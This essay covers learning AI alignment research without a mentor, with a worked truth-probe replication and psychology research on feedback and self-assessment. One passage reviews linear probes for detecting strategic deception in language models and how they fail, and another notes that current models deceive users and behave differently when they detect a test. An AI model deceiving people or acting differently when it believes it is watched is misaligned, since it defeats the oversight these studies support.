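# Studying Alignment Research Alone: Feedback, Isolation and Self-Assessment

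## What does a person studying alignment alone go without?

AI alignment research studies how to build AI systems that do what people intend, without unintended harmful behavior. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the notice for a £15 million research fund, describes the aim as systems that "reliably act as we intend them to". The institute's *Our priority research areas* divides the work into two problems: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and designing systems that don't attempt them.

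Alignment researchers write code, run experiments on AI systems, sometimes prove theorems, and publish papers or blog posts. Learners produce the same things on a smaller scale. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), a part-time course, ran in Sydney and Melbourne in 2025. Its participants programmed standard tests for AI models, tried to change a model's behavior by altering its internal state, and built an evaluation of how well a model can judge its own thinking, according to TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*.

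A solo learner studies alignment without a supervisor, team or institution that regularly checks their work. Textbooks, code and papers are mostly free online, so a solo learner mainly lacks feedback, which is information from a source other than their own opinion about how good a piece of work is or how to improve it.

### Why people learn alone

Mentors, experienced researchers who regularly discuss a learner's work and decisions, are scarce. MATS Research, which runs a well-known mentoring program, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025. In their account, each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so organizations hire people who need very little supervision. MATS Research presents this as a synthesis of impressions, and it has some interest in the conclusion because it raises money to train juniors. But ojorgensen had already named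 mentor time as the bottleneck in *How to upskill in AI Safety after AGISF*, a forum post for people who had finished an introductory safety course, and inferred that many capable people would have to study more independently.

The usual way around the shortage is a selective program, such as a fellowship, that gives participants a mentor, peers and often money. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026).

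Programs also tend to be full-time and far from home. TARA's organizers designed their course for people who cannot pause a job or degree, or leave their family for months. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, wrote in a comment on Hobbhahn's *Some advice on independent research* (2022) that he did not want to move to another city, and that few if any organizations that might have made him an offer would take remote workers. Money is another obstacle. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, a researcher who had tried for four years and received nine months of funding called funding the main requirement, because it made everything else possible. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) raises the worry that the field selects for people who can afford a long period of uncertainty. That essay concerns career changers in operations and communications, but an engineer with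 children faces the same financial problem.

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth (2021) argued that the field has no agreed way of framing its problems and therefore needs people who are not tied to anyone's existing agenda. Hobbhahn, who had a good experience of independent work, argued that people who can already set an agenda and correct their own mistakes are the ones institutions would like to hire, while those who can't yet do so need colleagues most. Hobbhahn listed real exceptions, including people who want part-time work and people whose topic no organization has taken up, but most beginners who study alone are among those who need colleagues.

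### What a supervisor and colleagues supply

Universities tend to expect one person, the advisor, to provide the help that someone studying alone lacks. Wilson (2025), in *Rethinking How We Discuss the Guidance of Student Researchers in Computing*, divides that help into six roles. An advisor steers the student toward a finished thesis, while a mentor passes on the norms of the profession. A manager hires the student, assigns tasks and comments on the results. A collaborator does part of the research, a coach builds skills, and a sponsor makes introductions and puts the student forward for opportunities. Wilson drew the list mainly from US computing departments and did not measure the value of any role. Different people can fill these roles, so a student may have several collaborators and a mentor who is not the advisor. A person studying alone lacks all six but does not need to find one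 person to fill them all.

A person studying alone goes without code review, in which another person or an AI model reads code to find errors before anyone trusts its results. A colleague might notice in minutes that a script tests a model on the same examples it was trained on. A learner working alone can miss that mistake for a whole project because the program runs without raising an error. AI coding assistants have made a second reader more valuable. MATS Research's interviewees reported that senior engineers recognize and correct badly designed AI-written code, while juniors often accept it and build something that has to be rewritten.

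A person studying alone also lacks a skeptical colleague to question their results. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, Nanda (2025) advises beginners to assume by default that their findings are false, and warns that being convinced of a hypothesis is very different from its being true. A colleague who hasn't spent weeks on the project can doubt its findings more easily than the learner can. Nanda often sees newcomers rely on weak evidence for a positive finding because they believe only positive findings are worth sharing.

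A person studying alone lacks colleagues who have been around for some years and know what other people have tried. Nanda describes lines of work that were popular for a year or so, then ran into their limits and fell out of favor. A newcomer who catches up by reading will find the enthusiastic papers but may never learn that the field has moved on. Wentworth similarly warns that an idea that seems new may well be old if it uses the same tools that most people in the field already have. Publishing the idea won't necessarily reveal this, because experienced researchers ignore most posts that look unpromising to them unless the writer asks them directly.

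A supervisor can also tell a student to stop. Hobbhahn sketched how a solo project tends to go when nobody does this. The researcher wins a grant for a plausible idea, hits obstacles, narrows the question, finds it still too ambitious, and publishes an unfinished fragment as the money runs out. Readers are kind about it, but the researcher is dissatisfied. Nobody with authority tells the researcher in the second month that the plan will not work. The sketch is a composite drawn from experience, so it cannot show how common the pattern is.

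A person studying alone also lacks a clear standard for what counts as good enough. Scientists reflecting on their own careers in *Prioritizing Mentorship as Scientific Leaders* credited mentors with passing on tacit knowledge of methods, experimental design and data analysis, which rarely gets written down. Without it, a learner has trouble even judging where their own work stands. In *Research Without Permission*, a 38-year-old building a new career from a desk at home addresses other people who are unsure whether their ideas "count". A degree settles some of this by ending in a certificate, but independent research, as Hobbhahn points out, has no equivalent unless the researcher creates one.

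Company is the last of these, and it does more than relieve loneliness. *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* describes two months of independent work, the first at home and the second at a desk in a shared office. The desk made a large difference because other people made the researcher take breaks, listened to frustrations and gave quick reactions to the work. A solo learner also has no colleagues who can vouch for them later. MATS Research found that employers trust direct experience of working with a candidate, or the word of a respected colleague who has it, more than credentials, interviews and even publications.

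It is hard to say how much all this is worth. When Nanda started supervising, the difference a weekly meeting made came as a great surprise. TARA asked the 19 people who completed its course how likely they would have been to finish the same curriculum alone. The average answer was 41.8 percent, and nine of them answered 30 percent or lower. These are guesses from people who had chosen a structured course and liked it, and they concern finishing exercises, which is easier than doing sound research. ojorgensen ranked studying alone far below every other arrangement, but was unsure how much of the others' advantage came from mentors and how much from having enthusiastic people to work with.

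Not every student with a supervisor gets the services above, either. Wilson notes that faculty receive little or no training in guiding research, and that what makes a student most productive for the professor may differ from what teaches the student most. Nanda thinks many mentors are not great researchers. It is therefore fairer to compare studying alone with ordinary supervision, which is uneven in quality, than with ideal supervision.

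### An experiment rebuilt at home

A software engineer who studies alignment in the evenings might attempt a replication, which means re-running or rebuilding a published experiment to see whether it produces the reported result.

A model is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer has tuned automatically. A language model is a model that produces text. During training, the computer shows the model examples and gradually adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. Test data are examples held back from training, so the score on them reflects how well the model handles new cases. A random seed is a number that fixes the computer's random choices, such as the order of the examples. Repeating a run with several seeds shows how much the score varies by chance. A baseline is a simple method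 or known score that a new result should improve on.

Interpretability is the part of alignment research that studies what happens inside a model. As a language model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a small, simple model that researchers train to predict some property of the sentence from those activations.

The engineer picks Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth*, who studied what activations look like when a language model reads true and false statements. It is a realistic choice. ARENA, a free curriculum that teaches alignment through coding exercises, sets this paper as a replication, and Marks and Tegmark have published their code, which anyone with a copy of the LLaMA language model can run. She feeds the model statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Peru" and saves the activations for each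 one as a list of numbers *x*. Her probe multiplies each number in *x* by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

p(true) = σ(w · x + b)

Here *w* is the list of weights, *b* is the constant and σ is the squeezing function. The loss is −log p for a true statement and −log(1 − p) for a false one, so a confident wrong answer produces a large loss. Training finds the *w* and *b* with the lowest average loss. She then counts how many test statements the probe sorts correctly. Suppose she gets 94 percent right and the published figure for her setup is 95 percent (both numbers are invented). If half the statements are true, guessing would get about 50 percent right. She is pleased with her result but has nobody to show it to.

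### Four questions about one number

Feedback on her 94 percent result could address whether the code is right, whether the claim is true, whether the question matters, or whether she is getting better at research. A source that can help with one of these may not help with the others.

The close match is decent evidence that her code is correct, because most careless mistakes, such as pairing statements with the wrong labels, would drag the score toward 50. But it doesn't rule out mistakes that inflate the score. If some test statements had slipped into the training data, a poor probe could land near the published figure by accident. The match rules out much more if she wrote her own version from the paper's description than if she downloaded the original code and ran it. In that case she would have inherited any error in the original, and the match would mainly confirm that she installed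 everything properly. A patient programmer who knew nothing about alignment could settle whether the code is correct by checking her script line by line.

That programmer could not tell her whether the model internally represents truth, and a probe can score well for other reasons. In the discussion of *How well do truth probes generalise*, a co-author of the original paper reported tests on versions of LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on one kind of statement carried over to other kinds better in the larger models. The suggested explanation was that small models represent surface features of the text, which may be enough for a probe to work with. A person working at home will probably use a small model because it fits on her hardware. Even if her code is flawless, her 94 percent could still reflect something about the wording of the statements.

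Professionals face the same gap. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes to tell deceptive responses from honest ones and reached AUROC scores between 0.96 and 0.999. AUROC is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen deceptive response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Despite these scores, the team judged the probes insufficient as a robust defense. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) described probes of this type picking up spurious correlations and flagging responses that were not deceptive, and found that performance depended heavily on the pair of instructions used in training. Kumar (2026) noted that probes scoring above 0.96 on clean benchmarks collapse when the data change, and studied the problem across Gemma 3 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters.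 For this question, the engineer needs someone who knows such failures and can name the test that would expose them.

If the claim holds up, the engineer still has to judge whether it matters to the field, and the advice she will find on this conflicts. Wentworth advises starting with what the most important problems in alignment are and how she is going to solve them, and thinks having no answer is probably the most common mistake among newcomers. When a beginner asked how to tell a worthwhile question from an obvious one, Nanda replied that this is research taste, the judgment to tell promising questions, experiments and explanations from poor ones, and that at the start it is better not to care and to learn how to do anything at all. Wentworth was writing for people with strong technical training who wanted grants to pursue their own agenda, while Nanda was addressing people who had yet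 to finish a small project. Hobbhahn's distinction between doing research and building skills settles the engineer's case fairly well. A replication needs no further justification as practice, and Hobbhahn rejects the idea that novel work is always better. If she wants it to count as a contribution, she has to explain what a truth probe on a small model would let anyone do about a dangerous large one, which accuracy on her test data cannot show.

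It is even harder for her to tell whether she is improving, because her results are evidence about the experiment rather than her ability. She could not have built this probe six months ago, but ARENA's exercises come with guidance, her AI assistant may have written half the script, and the next project may go faster only because it is easier. Going straight to harder work is not a reliable way to find out. Jozdien, replying to Hobbhahn, recalled attempting original work early on without the background to recognize what was new, then getting discouraged and putting off further work for a long time, even though the feedback on those first attempts had been useful. Even close observers find this kind of judgment difficult. Some of the organizations MATS Research interviewed said that a three-month fellowship project is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who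 performs well only under close supervision. The engineer would need several comparable projects, done with about the same amount of help, and someone else to judge them.

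## Which research skills can be learned without a teacher?

Experience makes people better at a task only when they find out how their decisions turned out. The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the term "kind" for learning environments where feedback is accurate, plentiful and links each outcome to the judgment behind it, and "wicked" for those where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. *Is teaching a wicked game* repeats two of Hogarth's examples. A meteorologist soon learns whether the forecast was right, while an emergency room physician has to decide fast and gets little reliable feedback on the results.

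A wicked environment can also make people confident in a mistake. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a New York physician famous in the early twentieth century for diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms were clear. He felt each patient's tongue and predicted typhoid. He was invariably right, which seemed to confirm his skill, but his hands were carrying the infection from one patient to the next.

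Hogarth and colleagues compare the setting in which a person learns with the setting where they apply the lesson. The learning environment is kind if the two match or differ only by random noise, and wicked if they differ systematically, in which case more experience of the same sort may not help. For example, the learning setting may leave out part of the setting where the lesson is applied. Someone who learns what good research looks like from published papers rarely sees failed projects, so they have little chance to learn how promising ideas differ from those that only sounded promising. One bad outcome may also put a person off an option for good. A learner whose first probe fails because of a mislabeled file may decide that probes don't work and never try another.

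### Two conditions for trusting a hunch

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgment, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose quick judgments were often excellent. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they largely agreed on when a professional's intuition deserves trust. The environment must have regular patterns, so that certain cues reliably go with certain outcomes, and the person must have enough practice to learn those patterns, with quick and unambiguous feedback. A nurse on an infant ward can meet both conditions, because infants show early signs of illness and she sees many cases. A stock trader can't meet the first, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already be reflected in the price.

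An activity can have regular patterns even when individual outcomes are unpredictable. In poker, for example, good bets make money over many hands, even though a player can lose any one of them. This matters for research because a sensible experiment often yields nothing.

Kahneman and Klein also found that professionals tend to be skilled at some of their tasks and not others. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud badly. By the same reasoning, a software engineer who can sense where a bug is hiding has no particular reason to trust her sense of which alignment problem is worth six months of work. The two hunches may feel the same to her, because people have no inner signal that separates a skilled intuition from a lucky or baseless one. Weak but consistent evidence also tends to make people overconfident, and someone who works alone and rereads her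 own notes collects a lot of it.

### Skills in order of feedback speed

Nanda's guide for beginners in interpretability sorts research skills by how long feedback takes. The table's last column applies this ordering to someone working alone.

| Wait for feedback | Skills | What a solo learner can check against |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result | Error messages, plots, tests with known outputs |
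| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results | Exercises and published explanations, though a write-up needs a reader |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; deciding whether to continue; rejecting bad ideas without trying them | Written predictions, compared with what happened |
| Months | Coming up with good research ideas | Very little within any one project |

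The skills in the top row are harder to learn alone than they look. Nanda includes some slower skills among the fast ones, such as noticing a subtle bug or a result that doesn't support the conclusion drawn from it. The engineer finds out within seconds if her program crashes, but she gets no feedback if it runs and prints a believable wrong number, which she may even find encouraging. So she can learn to get experiments running on her own fairly quickly, but learning to get them right takes longer.

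Nanda advises beginners to learn the fast skills first and avoid needing the slow ones. After at most a month on the basics, they should spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. If they work full-time, they can finish between two and twenty of these in the time it would take to complete a fraction of an ambitious project. After each one, they should spend at least an hour reviewing what worked, what didn't and what they would do differently. They don't have to choose good problems yet, because they can extend someone else's paper. For example, the engineer from the previous section could follow Nanda's suggestion to rebuild the truth probes on a newer model, then look for statements on which they fail. Longer projects come later, in sprints that each end with a decision to continue or stop.

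This advice fits interpretability better than some other kinds of alignment research. Nanda considers interpretability unusually easy to learn alone because its experiments are short and need modest computing power. A beginner whose experiments each take two weeks can't finish twenty in a month. She would have to shrink them, and what she learned from the smaller versions might not carry over.

Short projects also let beginners be wrong without losing much time. Nanda warns that novices generally develop conviction about research directions well before they learn to doubt bad ones. The warning draws on Nanda's experience mentoring people who arrived too attached to flawed ideas and did not engage well with criticism. Seeing a few exciting ideas fail tended to help them. A learner can see such a failure without a teacher if the experiment makes it plain. But she has to test the idea hard enough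 for it to fail, and she may not notice when she isn't doing so, since an essay in Nanda's series on how to do research, *My research process*, points out that too little skepticism just feels like doing research.

### Borrowing a known answer

Hogarth and colleagues suggest building kind environments on purpose. In earlier experiments, Hogarth and Soyer showed people the outcomes of a random process one at a time instead of describing the process. The participants then accurately answered probability questions that people usually get wrong.

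A learner can practise programming alone using coding exercises with automatic tests. A course such as ARENA gives her an unfinished function to complete, then a test checks its output against known correct answers. If her function averages over the wrong dimension of a table of activations, the test fails at once, and she can fix the mistake while she still remembers her reasoning. She can repeat this dozens of times in a weekend.

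But somebody else has already decided which function to write, what it should return and which mistakes to test for. In her own project, she has to make those decisions. In Hogarth's terms, L (the setting where she learns) contains only part of T (the setting where she applies what she has learned).

Replicating a paper leaves more of the decisions to the learner and still gives her a published result to compare with her own. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, a guide from 2022, calls replication essential practice for people who want to run experiments on a research team. It quotes a rough test from the AI company DeepMind, which was probably interested in interviewing research engineers who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. That figure dates from before AI models could write most of the code, so reaching it with an AI assistant today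 is weaker evidence of a learner's own skill.

A score can match the published one by accident, as the engineer's 94 percent did. She makes this more likely by looking for errors while the scores differ and stopping when they agree. If she fixes one of two bugs that pushed her score in opposite directions, the score moves away from the published figure, and she may undo a correct fix. The published score then influences the evidence meant to test her work, much as the physician's hands did.

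Matching several published scores is better evidence that a program works than matching one. Suppose a faulty program has a one in ten chance of landing close to any given score. If the errors in different scores were independent, it would land close to four of them only once in 10,000 tries. The real chance is higher because one bug can shift all four scores together. The check is stronger if the scores come from conditions that should give different results, such as an early layer of the model where the probe should do badly and a middle layer where it should do well.

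A mismatch is also ambiguous, because she may have made a mistake, the paper may leave out an important detail, or the published result may be wrong. Nanda tells newcomers that papers are very often flawed and some are false, which beginners tend not to suspect. If the original code is public, she can run it unchanged. If it reproduces the published score, the mismatch comes from a difference between that code and hers, and she can look for it by swapping in one piece at a time until the score changes. If it doesn't, the cause may be her software versions, her copy of the model or the paper itself, and she will probably need to ask someone.

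Even a perfect replication doesn't test a paper's explanation of its results. Nanda gives the example of RMU, a method for making a model lose specified knowledge. The original paper claimed that RMU worked by finding a meaningful direction among the model's activations. Later researchers found that a random direction worked just as well, provided it was large enough to disrupt the model. A careful beginner could have reproduced the original scores and still believed the wrong explanation for them.

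### Faster practice at choosing problems

Researchers can't look up whether an untried idea is good. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, pointed out in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) that testing one idea often takes months, so a researcher gets feedback on their taste only a few times a year. Olah's exercises provide worse feedback, but much more often.

In the main exercise, the learner writes down a list of ideas and a mentor rates each from 1 to 10. They then discuss the ones they still disagree on. Nanda adds that learners should record their own ratings before seeing the mentor's, and predict a mentor's answer before asking any question. A learner who rated an idea 8 and hears that the mentor rated it 3 learns in five minutes that one of them knows something the other doesn't. *My research process* compares this with supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples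 labelled with the right answer.

Two other exercises need no mentor. The learner can write down how she expects her research ideas to turn out, then compare that with the results when someone else publishes one of them. She needs the written record because people easily persuade themselves afterwards that they knew the outcome. She can also stop reading a paper after its introduction, predict the methods and main results, and then read on. Doing this with three papers a week gives her about 150 predictions to review after a year.

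Papers are a selected sample, as Nanda acknowledges, so someone who trains on them may learn to predict what gets published. Someone who trains on a mentor's ratings likewise learns the mentor's taste, including its mistakes. Olah's essay quotes the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who thought that most of his own errors came from heeding respected mentors' criticism, and that most of his best work was work everybody had initially dismissed. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored good advice and got nowhere seldom get quoted. The evidence that these exercises work is also thin. Olah thought they had helped him and the occasional person he mentored, but he presented them in a rough note that he might not stand by on reflection.

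### Feedback that makes people worse

Getting an outside opinion does not guarantee improvement. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, combined 607 comparisons covering 23,663 observations. They measured each effect as

d = (average score with feedback − average score without) / standard deviation

Feedback improved performance on average (d = 0.41). If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person who received feedback did better than about 66 percent of those who did not. But in over a third of the comparisons, feedback lowered performance. Chance variation did not explain these declines, and praise was on average no less likely than criticism to cause them.

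In their explanation, feedback helps when it directs attention to the gap between people's work and the standard for the task, and helps less, or does harm, when it directs attention to the people themselves. According to the summary in *Performance support*, the largest gains come on a familiar task, from feedback that contains cues for learning and nothing that draws attention to the self. For example, "You chose the layer using the test data, so choose it again using a separate set" gives the engineer a next step, while "You're clearly talented" and "this isn't at the level we expect" leave her thinking about what kind of person she is.

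CEBMa, a center that reviews research for managers, cites John Hattie's synthesis of 23 meta-analyses, which found that feedback had an average effect of d = 0.73. It also notes that several meta-analyses found effects that varied widely with the circumstances. Meta-analyses often share studies, so the 23 are not independent confirmations. Kluger and DeNisi's studies did not involve alignment research, and a beginner's first project is hardly a familiar task, but the findings probably apply to researchers too. A solo learner who gets one outside comment in three months has good reason to ask for it on a specific claim or piece of code.

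### Theory gets less feedback than experiments

An experimenter can at least see her model behave in ways she did not predict. The 2022 career guide says people who lead theoretical alignment work need extremely strong judgment because of "the lack of feedback loops from reality". Much of this work concerns AI systems more capable than any that exist, so nobody can build them and watch what happens.

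Mathematical work is partly an exception. A student can learn to prove things alone, much as she can learn to program, because a proof-checking program can verify every step of a proof written in its language. But the program can't check whether her definition of a "safe" agent describes anything anyone should want. In more philosophical work, where the difficulty is finding the right definition, almost the only test available is argument with other people.

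People disagree about how far this applies to the whole field. Robert, a software engineer who joined the team behind the forum LessWrong in 2022, wrote that under some models of the alignment problem there is currently no feedback loop, unlike in global health, where people can measure whether a treatment saves lives. He added that this isn't true under other models. Nanda's guide gives a reason to disagree with the pessimistic view: current AI models already deceive users and behave differently when they detect a test, and researchers can study this directly. The disagreement depends on whether what works on those AI models will keep working on much more capable AI. No experiment a beginner can run will settle that, but people who run experiments regularly find out that they were wrong about something, which may not happen to those who only do theory.

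### What a mentor has to show in person

When asked about teaching research one to one, Wentworth distinguished skills that people learn faster with a mentor from skills that hardly anyone learns without one. A textbook can warn against common mistakes, but people need practice to recognize them in their own work. A mentor points out mistakes as they happen, then explains the general pattern. A learner without a mentor can still acquire the first kind of skill from books and projects, but will spend more time stuck.

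Wentworth thought one-to-one mentorship was basically the only way to pass on another kind of knowledge, which mentors don't notice they have or don't know how to explain. The mentor demonstrates and the learner tries, in either order, and the learner gradually picks up what the mentor does differently, even if neither can describe it. Kahneman and Klein's account makes this plausible, since skilled people are often unaware of the cues that guide them and so can't include them in a guide for beginners.

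A solo learner may be able to pick up some research judgment by watching someone else work. Neel Nanda posts recordings of himself doing research, including his wrong turns, which show how quickly he drops an unpromising plot. A learner could pause a recording, write down what she would do next, and compare her choice with his. This would show her where they differ, but she would still need someone to watch her work and point out habits she doesn't know she has.

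## How well can people judge their own ability?

A learner whose work nobody else sees has to judge it herself. Psychologists measure the accuracy of such judgments by asking people to rate an ability, testing them on it, and calculating the correlation *r* between ratings and results. An *r* of 0 means the ratings have no relation to the results, and 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly. Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, averaged the results of 22 meta-analyses on subjects from exams to sport and found *r* = 0.29. A separate meta-analysis, *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, found 0.32.

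If self-ratings and results both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.29 means that, of two people, the one with the higher self-rating is better about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The correlation is low partly because tests are imperfect, but correcting for this in ten of the meta-analyses only raised the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.35.

Zell and Krizan also compared the conditions under which people rated themselves.

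| Condition | Higher correlation | Lower correlation |
|---|---|---|
| What people rated | A specific ability: 0.28 | Their ability in general: 0.18 |
| Who or what scored them | An objective test: 0.30 | Another person's judgment: 0.22 |
| Familiarity of the task | Familiar: 0.32 | Unfamiliar: 0.26 |
| Complexity of the task | Simple: 0.32 | Complex: 0.20 |
| Field | Language skills: 0.63 | Nonverbal skills, such as spotting lies: 0.09 |

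The researchers think language learners judge their own ability so well because they get constant feedback and can check whether a word is right. By contrast, people seldom find out whether someone lied to them. Some of these comparisons rest on only two meta-analyses, so the smaller differences may be chance. People who rated themselves after doing a task were about as accurate (0.29) as people who did so beforehand (0.27), although researchers had expected the later ratings to be more accurate. Finishing a project alone may therefore teach a learner little about how well she did it.

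Nobody seems to have measured how accurately people learning alignment judge their own ability. Their self-ratings are probably near the bottom of the range for accuracy, because research is complex and new to them, other people judge their work, and feedback is rare. A learner has little hope of judging whether she is good at research, but she can answer narrower questions by trying, such as "Could I write a truth probe this afternoon without an AI assistant, and show that no test statement appears in the training data?"

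### The Dunning-Kruger effect

A correlation can't show whether people rate themselves too high or too low. Justin Kruger and David Dunning studied this in 1999 with tests of logical reasoning, grammar and humor. People in the bottom quarter put themselves at the 62nd percentile, meaning they thought they had beaten 62 percent of the others. Kobler, Clemson and colleagues put the overestimate at about 50 points in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026). The best performers slightly underrated themselves.

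Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that people need the same knowledge to do a task well and to recognize that someone has done it well (summarized in Koch, 2026, *Beyond the Steeper Curve*). A learner who has never heard of test data leaking into training data will make that mistake and have no reason to look for it.

The pattern can appear without any special blindness, though. Suppose everyone guesses that they are at the 60th percentile, whatever their skill. The bottom quarter's true average is the 12.5th percentile and the top quarter's is the 87.5th, so the errors are

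bottom quarter: 60 − 12.5 = 47.5 points too high

top quarter: 87.5 − 60 = 27.5 points too low

This comes close to the famous 50 points, yet nobody in the example has more insight than anyone else. The effect is milder when guesses are slightly informative. If guesses spread as widely as true percentiles and correlate with them at 0.29, the bottom quarter guesses 49 on average, about 37 points too high, and the top quarter guesses 71, about 17 points too low. Luck adds to the effect, because the lowest scorers on any one test include some people who judged themselves reasonably but had a bad day.

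Later studies have found the pattern again in large samples, including one of 3,543 people by Jansen and colleagues (2021). Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Why the unskilled are unaware*, a team that included both Kruger and Dunning, had replicated it too. To separate luck from misjudgment, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, fitted a model to the 2021 data:

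expected share of correct answers = Φ(skill)

expected guess about that share = Φ((skill + b) / σ)

Φ turns a number on an open-ended scale into a share between 0 and 1. A positive *b* means people overrate themselves, and a σ above 1 means their guesses vary too little with their skill. The estimates were *b* = 0.23 and σ = 1.78, so luck on the test doesn't explain the whole pattern. But the model uses a single σ for everyone in a group, so it can't show that the unskilled are worse judges than the skilled.

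Two findings have held up fairly well. People overrate themselves on average, and the lowest performers do so by the most points. Researchers still dispute whether incompetence itself makes people worse at judging their own ability. A learner also can't use the Dunning-Kruger effect to work out where she ranks, because a confident person isn't necessarily in the bottom quarter and someone who worries about the effect may still be.

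### Flattery and self-doubt

People want their opinions of themselves to be pleasant as well as accurate. In a 1989 study by Dunning, Judith Meyerowitz and Amy Holzberg, students comparing themselves with their peers rated themselves more favorably on vague traits such as "sophisticated" than on narrow ones such as "punctual". The ratings became less flattering when the researchers restricted the criteria that students could use. "Good at research" is also vague, so a strong programmer can count her clean code toward it, and a strong writer can count her clear blog posts.

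People may define a trait by their own strengths simply because those come to mind first, so the experiment doesn't prove that vanity is responsible. Other people's praise can also distort self-assessment. Zell and Krizan point out that people give praise to be liked, and that recipients tend to take it as information about their ability. A learner whose posts get only friendly comments could make the same mistake.

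Wanting to be accurate may not stop people from overestimating themselves. In their second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues offered participants a 50 pence bonus for estimating their own scores well. The 207 people who worked without AI got 9.7 of 20 questions right on average but thought they had got 13.6. A stronger incentive might still help, since the bonus was small and the experiment had no group without the bonus for comparison.

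People also underestimate themselves. Psychologists use the term impostor phenomenon for capable people who believe they have fooled everyone and will soon be found out. Joyce Ehrlinger and Dunning showed in 2003 that a low opinion of one's own ability can affect how one judges a particular performance. Women and men did about equally well on a science quiz, but the women, who had rated their scientific ability lower beforehand, also rated their performance lower. They were less interested in entering a science competition afterwards.

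Underrating herself may be the harder error for a solo learner to correct. If she submits a paper she thinks too highly of, reviewers reject it, but if she underrates the paper and never submits it, she never learns that it was good enough. Zell and Krizan cite evidence that people with low opinions of their competence stay out of careers in which they might have succeeded. But not every doubt is an impostor feeling. Someone three months into a difficult field who feels that she doesn't know what she is doing may be right, and reassurance won't help her decide what to study next.

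### When an AI assistant does part of the work

Before AI assistants, a learner could infer something about her ability from what she produced, because it was all her own work. Koch argues that AI breaks this connection because it can improve her output a lot and her understanding only a little, while she judges herself by the output. Fluent explanations may add to the problem. Koch cites an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations from an AI model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

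In their first experiment, Fernandes and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test and required them to consult ChatGPT on every one. Participants got 13.0 right on average but thought they had got 16.5. Jansen and colleagues' participants, who worked unaided, had averaged 9.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, so the typical person using it did no better than ChatGPT did by itself.

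In the second experiment, which had its own comparison group, people with AI overrated themselves by 3.8 points and people without it by 3.9. AI improved scores, and people's estimates of their scores rose by about the same amount. This doesn't support the conclusion that AI made them overconfident, or Koch's claim that the gap between real and imagined performance widens. Neither group had much sense of which answers were wrong. People had been more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 62 percent of the time with AI and 61 percent without it. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overrated themselves slightly more, which is a concern for anyone studying alignment.

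A high score with AI is also a poor guide to what someone can do without it. Koch describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 assistant did 48 percent better than the control group during practice, but 17 percent worse on a later exam without it. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, add that the students did not notice the decline. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles also did better with AI than they later did alone. Those who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, though participants had chosen whether to ask.

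*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes the experiment closest to a solo learner's situation, which was part of a research program at the AI company Anthropic. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 developers to complete two short tasks with a Python library that none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including the full solution, and half could not. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic's summary, and the largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks. The developers without AI ran into a median of three errors each, compared with one in the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned the library by fixing those errors.

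Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything averaged 39 percent. The seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65 percent and were nearly as fast. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it about that code averaged 86 percent. These groups are tiny, and their members chose their own approach, so the better learners may have asked better questions. The assistant was also a chat window running GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that write and run code on their own to leave people with even less understanding.

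The developers were aware of this. Those without AI correctly reported learning more, and some in the AI group wrote that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. But they answered these questions just after a quiz had exposed those gaps, and a person studying alone has to write her own quiz.

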